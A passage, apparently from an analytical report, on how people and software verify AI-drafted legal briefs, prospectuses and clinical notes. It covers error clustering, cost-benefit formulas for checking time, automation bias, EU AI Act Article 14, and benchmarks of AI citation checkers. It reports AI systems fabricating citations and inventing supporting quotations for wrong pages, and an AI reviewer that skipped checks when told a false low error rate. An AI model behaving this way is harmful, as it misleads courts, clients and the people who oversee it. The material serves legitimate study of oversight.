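These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong citation doesn't change the odds of another. Real errors tend to cluster, presumably because some authors rely on AI much more than others. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 fabricated citations that an AI-detection company found by scanning 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The citations were in 53 papers, a few of which had between 4 and 13 each. If they had been distributed at random, they would have been in about 99 papers.

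Errors can also cluster because an AI builds on its own mistakes. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a "domino effect" in systems that write research reports, where an early false claim leads to later ones. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, object more generally to multiplying a single error rate across a long text, because failures concentrate in a few hard decisions.

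The chance that a brief contains an error depends heavily on whether errors cluster. Suppose that in one brief out of ten, 20% of the citations are wrong, and the other nine briefs contain no errors. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance that a given brief contains an error falls from 55% to 10%. Each bad brief has eight wrong citations on average. A reviewer who finds a third of the errors would almost never find all of them in such a brief, but would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one. If errors cluster, finding one is a strong reason to check everything else again. Heather Hersh's brief in *Fletcher* had 21 errors, which looks more like clustering than bad luck at a 2% error rate.

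### What a clean spot check proves

Reviewers of long documents may be tempted to check only a sample of the statements. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much confidence a sample with no errors should give. In one of their examples, a document has an even chance of being free of errors and otherwise contains exactly two. The reviewer picks statements at random and catches every error in those they check.

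Suppose a document is equally likely to contain two errors or none. If it has ten statements and the reviewer checks five without finding an error, the chance that the whole document is clean rises from 50% to about 82%. If it has 80 statements, the same five checks raise the chance only to 53%, because a document with two errors would pass them 88% of the time. To be 80% sure that the longer document is clean, the reviewer has to check 40 statements and find no errors. The share to check stays close to half as documents get longer, so a prospectus with 3,000 statements would need about 1,500 checks.

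A sample with no errors is stronger evidence that a document is accurate if errors cluster in certain documents, since a sample is more likely to include one of eight errors than one of two. But the signer seldom knows in advance whether errors cluster this way.

Partial checking works better when something indicates where the errors are. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of document work common in financial services, and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. When the AI gave no indication of its confidence, the person would have to review all of it. When the AI had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, but the remaining errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 setups. The 1% limit is also loose for a signed document. At that rate, a 40-citation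 brief would have a one in three chance of containing an error, and the prospectus would contain about 30 errors.

### A formula for checking time

None of this arithmetic includes the cost of checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the minutes a reviewer spends with the minutes that somebody later loses to an escaped error. His model uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in his example |
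|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the draft contains an error | Varies |
| V | Minutes the reviewer spends checking | The reviewer chooses |
| κ (kappa) | Average minutes it takes to find an error that is there | 5 |
| R | Minutes it takes to repair an error found in time | 10 |
| c | Minutes that an escaped error costs later | 600 |

Here q applies to the whole draft, which Lijo assumes contains at most one error that matters. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). When κ is 5, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

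The first minute of checking finds an existing error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. On average, that minute therefore saves q(c − R)/κ minutes. It is worth spending if the saving exceeds one minute, which happens when q is above a threshold:

q† = κ/(c − R) = 5/590 ≈ 0.85%

If the chance of an error before checking, q, is below the threshold q†, the best policy is not to check. Above the threshold, the reviewer should check until the chance of an undiscovered error, q × exp(−V/κ), has fallen to q†. The best checking time, V, is therefore κ ln(q/q†).

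| Chance of an error in the draft | Best checking time | Detection rate | Chance of an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The numbers are illustrative, and opening forty court decisions will take far more than 18 minutes. The last column shows, surprisingly, that improving the AI gives readers no more protection until its error rate falls below the threshold, because a sensible reviewer checks less as the AI improves and the two effects cancel exactly. Until then, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten only saves the reviewer 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes. Making errors easier to find does protect readers. If links to sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2, the threshold falls to 0.34%, and so does the chance of an escaped error.

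The cancellation depends on κ staying the same as errors become rarer, which may be too optimistic for human reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If κ rose from 5 to 10 minutes as the AI improved, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and a better AI could lead to more escaped errors.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

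The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows q. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, but the reviewer thinks the chance is 1%. They check for less than a minute when they should check for twelve. They save about 12 minutes on each draft, including the time they no longer spend on repairs, and look more productive than a careful colleague.

However, the chance of an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. If each escaped error loses 600 minutes, the extra errors lose an average of about 46 minutes per draft. Subtracting the 12 minutes saved leaves a net loss of about 34 minutes. A firm that measures only how long its staff take will miss this loss, particularly if it falls on somebody else.

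Overestimating the AI's error rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, so it makes sense for signers who are unsure of the error rate to assume it is high.

The exact figures depend on how quickly checking is assumed to find errors. Lijo tried other assumptions and found that the logarithmic formula failed, but trusting the AI too much still never slowed the work or reduced the number of errors that checking missed.

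### How many clean drafts justify skipping review

A firm that wants to stop checking needs evidence that its drafts fall below the threshold. If each draft had a 0.85% chance of containing an error, the chance that k drafts in a row were clean would be (1 − 0.0085)ᵏ. Lijo asks how long a clean run must be before that chance drops to 5%:

k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q†) ≈ 352

So the firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly, and find no errors, before it had good grounds for skipping the review. A firm that files 100 such briefs a year would need three and a half years, and would probably have changed its AI several times by then. The number of drafts needed also rises with the stakes. If an escaped error took up 100 hours instead of ten, the firm would need about 3,600 clean drafts.

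### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from quarterly reports filed with the SEC. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

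In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got past it. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes.

The reviewer missed all of those errors because it did not look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

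The formula's prediction of gradual change was less accurate. The reviewer made more lookups on average as the stated error rate rose, but in 96% of those reviews it checked either nothing or all nine figures. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) predicts similarly abrupt switches in a model of workers who decide whether to use AI and how hard to verify its output. The experiment also could not test whether the number of errors that get past review stays the same with a better AI, because checking all nine figures caught every error.

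It is therefore fairly good evidence that a false reputation for accuracy can make an automated reviewer check less carefully, but much weaker evidence that it would do the same to a lawyer with a deadline. The automated reviewer was given the costs in writing, which people who sign documents seldom are.

The drafting AI, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which put its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check was worthwhile at 4.5%, well above that rate, so skipping the review would have been reasonable for this narrow task at these stakes.

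### The cost-benefit test of negligence

Lijo's threshold closely resembles the negligence test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker and began to leak. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

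Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the seriousness of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P × L. Because the harbour was crowded and busy, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours. He did not require one at all times, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

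At Lijo's threshold, the first minute spent checking a draft (B = 1 minute) equals the chance that it exposes an error (P = q/κ) multiplied by the time saved by catching that error (L = c − R). In his formula, the same comparison applies to each further minute.

The same test applies to a single citation. Suppose checking one costs $50, as in the earlier example. If the citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, the check is worthwhile when an error would do more than $2,500 of total harm to the client, the opponent and the court. At 0.1% the harm would have to exceed $50,000, and at 0.01%, $500,000. A lawyer with an AI that accurate could argue that Hand's test excuses them from checking most citations.

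Some errors in a prospectus do far more harm than others. The miscounted customer in the earlier example caused $60 million in damages, so even a 0.1% chance of that error would justify spending up to $60,000 to remove it. A wrong address for notices might justify spending almost nothing. Because the issuing company is strictly liable, it has a reason to make these comparisons itself, and no judge has to decide what a reasonable check would have cost.

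### Where the law requires a check anyway

Courts have not accepted a low error rate as a reason to leave citations unchecked. Elrod, quoting a Florida decision, wrote that a lawyer using AI must "ensure that the legal propositions and authority generated are trustworthy", and stated no exception for accurate tools. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded a former government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, for filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations that he had failed to verify, which it called an abuse of the judicial process. The Tenth Circuit's new certificate will require a person to verify every cited authority, however reliable the AI is. Similarly, an underwriter that fails to investigate has no defence, even if an investigation would have found nothing.

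The lawyers in *Fletcher* and *Fivehouse* had filed false material, so those rulings do not settle what should happen to someone who files an unchecked brief that turns out to be accurate. A court would rarely find out that the brief had not been checked, but under the Tenth Circuit's rule, that person would have signed a false certificate.

There are good reasons to require the check. Few signers have close to 352 clean audits, so most who claimed that their AI's error rate was below the threshold would be guessing, and underestimating the rate does more harm than overestimating it. Much of that harm also falls on people other than the signer. Huang and colleagues show that workers who are neither lazy nor biased can rationally check too little when what they stand to lose differs from what their institution stands to lose.

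A cost-benefit rule would also change what the signature means. If signers stopped checking whenever the AI seemed reliable enough, a judge could learn little from a signature except that the AI is usually right. Regular checks are also a firm's best chance of noticing that an update has made the AI worse.

The main argument against checking everything is that it could use up the time AI saves. Yuvaraj (2025) raises this problem for legal practice in *The Verification-Value Paradox*. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he explains his hypothesis that any gain in efficiency brings a corresponding increase in the cost of verification. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that he offers no fresh, robust empirical evidence.

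Figures that Lijo takes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, suggest that checking drafts uses up much but not all of the time AI saves. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one. If a person reviews every draft, GPT-5 can therefore make the work at most about 3.6 times faster. If experts also redo every draft that is worse than their own work, the work is only about 1.1 times faster. Drafts from newer models probably need fewer repairs, but the average 109 minutes of review would remain.

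Checking everything can also put effort in the wrong place. A lawyer who spends three hours confirming citations that are almost never wrong has less time to look for a binding decision the draft left out.

A firm duty to check seems right for citations and quotations, because each check takes little effort and few firms can show that their error rate is low enough to justify stopping. Spending equal effort on all 3,000 statements in a prospectus is harder to defend. It would be more sensible to check every statement that could affect an investor's decision against its source, and to spend most of the remaining time on those where an error would do the most damage.

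## What human reviewers catch

The arithmetic on checking time assumed that the number of errors a reviewer finds rises predictably with the time spent. In experiments on people who review machine output, the relationship is less regular. Most of the experiments described here come from medicine, where clinicians approve AI-drafted messages or read scans with an AI's suggestion beside them. Researchers often plant a known number of errors in the output and count how many the reviewers miss.

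### Physicians approving AI drafts

In a simulation published by Biro and colleagues in 2025, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained planted errors, and some left out something important. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which collected published figures on human reviewers. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply.

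A detection rate that low gives little protection in a long document. In the earlier example of a 40-citation brief, the chance that at least one citation is wrong would still be more than 40% after review.

Physicians may check AI drafts more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer, and in practice they ignore most of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three live deployments in which clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one, they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Discarded drafts don't reach patients, so the simulation probably overstates how many faulty replies do. This is less reassuring for prospectuses and briefs, because a firm that adopts AI drafting to save time is unlikely to discard four out of five drafts.

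Surprisingly, the physicians did no worse on omissions than on errors, although O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions may be particularly hard to find. The replies were probably short, and a physician has a good idea of what an answer to a common question should contain. Someone reading a 300-page prospectus is much less likely to notice a missing covenant.

Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite found higher detection rates. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier, because a reader can often tell from the sentence that a word is missing. Two equally qualified people can therefore sign the same certificate after catching very different shares of the errors.

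### Following a wrong suggestion

Reviewers can miss an error because they never look at the evidence, or because the machine's answer changes how they interpret the evidence. The second problem is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Radiology is a good place to study this problem because the evidence is already on the reviewer's screen.

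In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists thought an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
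| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong almost a third of the time, which should have made an attentive reader suspicious. The radiologists did not also grade the same mammograms unaided, so they might have made some of these mistakes without the suggestions. Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. But ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

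Studies that count only how often people agree with a wrong suggestion can overstate automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) classed a trainee radiologist's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect one. On its own, that count doesn't distinguish trainees misled by the AI from those who would have made the same mistake without it.

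*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 46.7%, and for the most experienced it stayed at 63.3%.

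Experience seems to help, but the second study apparently had only three readers in each group, and in the first study even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Comparing a quotation with its source takes less judgment than grading a mammogram, so automation bias may cause fewer errors there. It is likely to matter more when a reviewer must decide whether a case supports a proposition.

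### Where review works

O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from a 2018 paper by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* compared the software's raw text with the version edited by a professional transcriptionist and the version signed by the physician, for 217 notes selected at random from two health care organisations. The percentages appear to be the shares of notes with at least one such error, which would be 138 and 17 of the 217.

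The overall error rate fell from 7.4% in the raw text to 0.4% after the transcriptionist's edit and 0.3% in the signed note. The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors, and the physicians removed roughly a quarter of the rest. The second estimate is very loose because the error rates are rounded, but the physicians in Biro's simulation removed a similar share.

Transcriptionists had an advantage because checking the text was their job, they could normally replay the dictation, and the raw text contained so many mistakes that nobody could assume it was right. O'Kane and colleagues point out that a fluent AI-drafted note containing a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

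This suggests that a law firm or an underwriter would gain more from one trained checker with the sources open than from another senior person reading the draft. If each senior reader independently catches a third of the errors, it takes eight readers to catch 95%. In practice it would take more, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

There is also strong evidence that people and AI can do better together, although in these trials the AI helps a person search rather than writing something for them to approve. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers per scan, and their reading workload was 44% lower. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found at least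 one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious areas, and in 40.4% without it.

The results were worse for open-ended diagnosis. In a randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must often have failed to use good answers, so involving a human can also make the result less accurate than the machine's.

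The difference may be how easily a reviewer can confirm a suggestion. A doctor can look at the spot the software marked, and a lawyer can open a linked page and compare a quotation. But a reviewer has no single spot to check when deciding whether a diagnosis fits the whole history or whether a prospectus leaves out a major risk.

### What we know about lawyers

There is much less evidence on how well lawyers review AI drafts. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, examines the state's rules and guidance on AI in legal work. He argues that lawyers cannot know how far to rely on a tool without evidence on how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Studies of legal AI have measured only how often particular tools failed at particular times.

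Some New York judges now treat a signature as certifying that the filer carefully reviewed any AI-assisted text. Williams objects that such a certificate can establish that a review took place, but not whether it worked. In his example, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

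Lawyers can't safely use an AI's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. A lawyer who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would have missed all of these errors.

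The police exercise described earlier, in which officers missed a false statement about a knife, resembles document review more closely than reading scans does. But it is only one exercise, and it is weak evidence of how well a lawyer with a case database open would catch errors. The medical figures are a rough guide for lawyers, and probably a rougher one for auditors and financial analysts, whose numbers often have to agree with each other.

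### What could raise the detection rate

The main reason for requiring a signature is to make the signer personally accountable, and there is some experimental evidence that accountability reduces errors. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Volunteers held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias. A signer's accountability is more remote than a volunteer's, because the reader may discover an error years later or never.

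Having the source document close by probably helps. The clinicians who had it beside them found about half of the omissions, well above the rate in Biro's simulation, but the two studies set different tasks. A link in a draft is useful only if the reviewer opens it and reads the page. Even then, the mammogram experiment shows that people can follow the machine with the evidence in front of them.

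Extra time should help too, but the human studies here provide more evidence about how long people spend than about how much each extra minute helps. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Hu and colleagues describe a live trial in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies, but the time they spent replying did not change. The clearest relationship between effort and errors caught comes from Lijo's AI reviewers, which caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

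People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who review the work of an AI that is nearly always right are also searching for rare targets, since it makes few errors.

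Experiments may therefore make reviewers look better than they are. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested radiologists on mammograms from women half of whom had cancer. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found cancer in about one woman in 200. A firm that tests its lawyers on a brief full of fake cases will have the same problem.

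The evidence is better for making people think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that force people to engage with a question in an experiment with 199 participants, published in 2021. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, and another made them wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm might struggle to get busy staff to use them.

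A reviewer could apply this to a prospectus by writing a short list before opening the draft. It might include the largest customers, the main lenders, any pending lawsuits and the terms the company is closest to breaching. The reviewer can then check the draft for each item. This seems particularly promising for catching omissions, although the experiment did not test document review.

Planting errors could keep reviewers alert, and it would also measure what they catch. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. It is unclear how much this would improve the review of legal or financial documents. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate also takes a fairly large number of planted errors. A reviewer who finds 19 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches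 at least 95% of errors, a firm would have to plant 59 and see the reviewer find them all. The firm would also have to make sure it removed every planted error before filing.

### Ben Green's objection

These results bear on an argument in Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green, a scholar of technology and government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in deciding who receives a benefit. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations and sometimes override good ones.

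His second claim, more troubling for anyone who relies on signatures, is that requiring a human check that does not work can be worse than requiring no check, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. The agency and its supplier can point to the human overseer when critics complain, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Without the promise of oversight, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or abandon it.

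The same thing could happen with AI-drafted documents. A company might hesitate to publish an unchecked AI-drafted prospectus but feel comfortable once a finance officer has signed it. If the officer catches a third of the errors, the prospectus is slightly better, but investors trust it far more than they should.

One reply is that the trials show review working when someone designs it carefully and measures the results. The Swedish trial compared cancers found, false alarms and cancers that appeared between screenings before anyone concluded that AI support was safe. Sánchez recommends measuring how clinicians perform with and without the AI, because a model's accuracy does not predict how accurate its users will be.

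This reply is convincing, but anyone who makes it accepts much of Green's case. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and submit it for public approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has the burden of proof. Few firms that use AI to draft documents seem able to meet that burden today, and the measures they already track can be misleading. Williams notes that when reviewers accept a high share of drafts on first review, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient.

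Green's argument is also weaker for some parts of a document than for others. A benefits officer may have no way to check a risk score, but anyone with access to a case database can check a quotation. Wrong quotations usually get through because nobody checked them, so a rule that makes people check should help. His argument is strongest for omissions and broad judgments, where even a conscientious signer may have little idea how many errors they are missing.

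Lawyers who stop drafting and only review may gradually lose some of the knowledge that lets them notice when a draft is wrong. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the fall.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

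Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to make human oversight workable, not just to require that somebody approve the output. Makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

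| | Article 14 and related duties | A bare signature requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The system's maker, and the organisation using it | The signer |
| Automation bias | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it | No mention |
| Training and support | The organisation must choose competent, trained overseers and support them | Left to the signer or employer |
| Power to reject the output | The system must allow it | The signer can refuse to sign |
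| Minimum detection rate | None | None |

Article 14 would not apply to most of the documents discussed here. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but generally not a tool that drafts a party's brief or a company's prospectus. Article 14 is still a useful model because it gives duties to the people who choose and build the tool.

Article 14's weak point is its reliance on awareness of automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Knowing about automation bias evidently does not prevent it, so an organisation could satisfy much of Article 14 with a training course and an on-screen warning while its reviewers still missed most errors.

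When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Two independent reviewers who each catch a third of errors would together catch about 56%, which is a clear improvement but still poor. The rule would help more if the organisation also had to test what its reviewers catch.

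Unlike a signature, Article 14 does not give the reader a named person who answers for the document. For AI-drafted filings, it would make sense to keep the signature and also require the firm to give signers the sources, have them note what they expect before they read the draft, and measure what share of errors they catch in documents like the ones they sign.

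## Using software to check the draft

People who review AI drafts miss many errors, so a signer may want software to look for them too. Whether the signer can rely on the result depends on what the software checks. Software can look up whether a case exists, whether a quotation matches the opinion, or whether a figure matches the company's ledger. Deciding whether a case supports a claim or whether a prospectus leaves out a material fact takes judgment, and software can get it wrong even with all the right documents.

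### What software can look up

Software can do many of these lookups without AI. A text search can check whether the quoted words appear in the opinion, and a lawyer can confirm the result in seconds.

AI can help check names and figures in running text. *HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts the names, dates and amounts from an AI's answer about a contract or court opinion, then checks whether they and the links between them appear in the source. The tool would score an accurate answer higher than a false one about 89% of the time. The researchers made many of the false answers by swapping names, the kind of error their tool is best at finding.

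Just asking a model to review a document is much less reliable. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers, including figures in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two models found 12.1% of the errors in an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Both were older open models, so current ones would probably do better. For a prospectus, a program that compares each number with the ledger still seems safer.

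A false statement can pass the check even when the software finds a matching record. In the earlier example of the miscounted customer, the 15% figure would have matched a ledger that listed the three subsidiaries separately.

### Finding errors in citations

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test of AI citation checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and put errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written summaries of court decisions, 258 of which were wrong. They tested six AI systems on 390 of the 1,300 items and gave the systems access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

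They measured each system's detection rate, which researchers call recall, and its precision, the share of flagged passages that really contained errors. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best F1 score when running the Opus 4.8 model. GPT-5 came second.

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
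|---|---|---|
| Precision | 76.1% | 40.8% |
| Detection rate, all errors | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| F1 score | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Detection rate: case that does not exist | 93.5% | 100% |
| Detection rate: name and reference number from different cases | 83.8% | 100% |
| Detection rate: altered quotation | 71.7% | 95.2% |
| Detection rate: misrepresented decision | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Detection rate: wrong page number | 3.6% | 52.8% |

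The other four systems, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-27B, had F1 scores between 18.6% and 40.0%. A signer might reasonably prefer GPT-5 to Claude Code. GPT-5 had a lower score, and about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, but it missed far fewer errors. The share of false alarms would probably be higher on real briefs, where errors are much rarer than in this test.

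Liu and colleagues describe misrepresented decisions as the hardest errors to detect. But in their figures, five of the six systems did worse on wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Excluding page numbers, misrepresentation was the hardest type of error for both of the leading systems.

Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. People who represent themselves are the least likely to have a commercial database that would show whether a flagged citation is genuine.

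### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

Citation accuracy did not improve steadily across the eight generations of ChatGPT that Liu and colleagues tested, though better models might make this checking less necessary. Early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures count only citations to cases that don't exist or whose names don't match the reference number, so they leave out misrepresented decisions.

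GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, so these rates are not current. The best recent evidence comes from a different task. In October 2026, Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings a cited case stood for. The right answer was "none of these" in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 38% of those 1,670, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. The leading models may do much better, since these are fairly cheap models and Demir ran them with little reasoning, but a company might use a cheap model to check thousands of citations.

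### Whether the cited case supports the claim

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verma took genuine citations, replaced either the whole case or only the page number, and gave the models the new text. The models caught 93% to 100% of the substituted cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages cited in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those cited in briefs.

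A wrong page from the right case is a reasonable stand-in for misrepresented authority, because it often discusses the same dispute without supporting the claim. In one example, the passage quoted a decision for the idea that statements must be read in context, but the substituted page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that wasn't on the page. It invented explanations of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, so a lawyer who reads the explanation instead of the page could become more confident in the error.

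A text search would have found many of these errors. When the passage contained a quotation and GPT-5 failed to notice that the citation gave the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. Verma also tried telling the models to confirm that the cited page itself supported the claim. For GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, this raised the detection rate in court opinions from 60% to 73%, but also raised the share of correct citations it flagged from 13% to 20%.

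*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports better results when models have the full opinion. The researchers gave seven models 3,396 short claims about New York decisions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% correctly, though the researchers had also used it to help build the test. Overall, the seven models labeled as supported 4.3% of the claims that an opinion contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it didn't address.

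Some of those mistakes are debatable. One claim described a conviction as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what the statute covers, but the opinion gave only the section number. A lawyer would probably not mind that addition, but should object if a draft includes a plausible rule that the court never discussed.

### Facts the draft leaves out

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a test of AI judges, which are models that check another model's work. The judges compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct and one flawed note. The flawed note left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in 202.

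When the flawed note contained a false statement, eight versions of the judge ranked it below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time. When the flaw was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. In practice, a judge has only one note to check, with no correct version for comparison. Of the versions that scored notes from 0 to 10, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags were almost no help in finding omissions.

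The researchers tried five remedies:

1. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy.
2. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no.
3. Asking eight times and combining the answers.
4. Rewording the instructions.
5. Having a program rewrite the instructions automatically.

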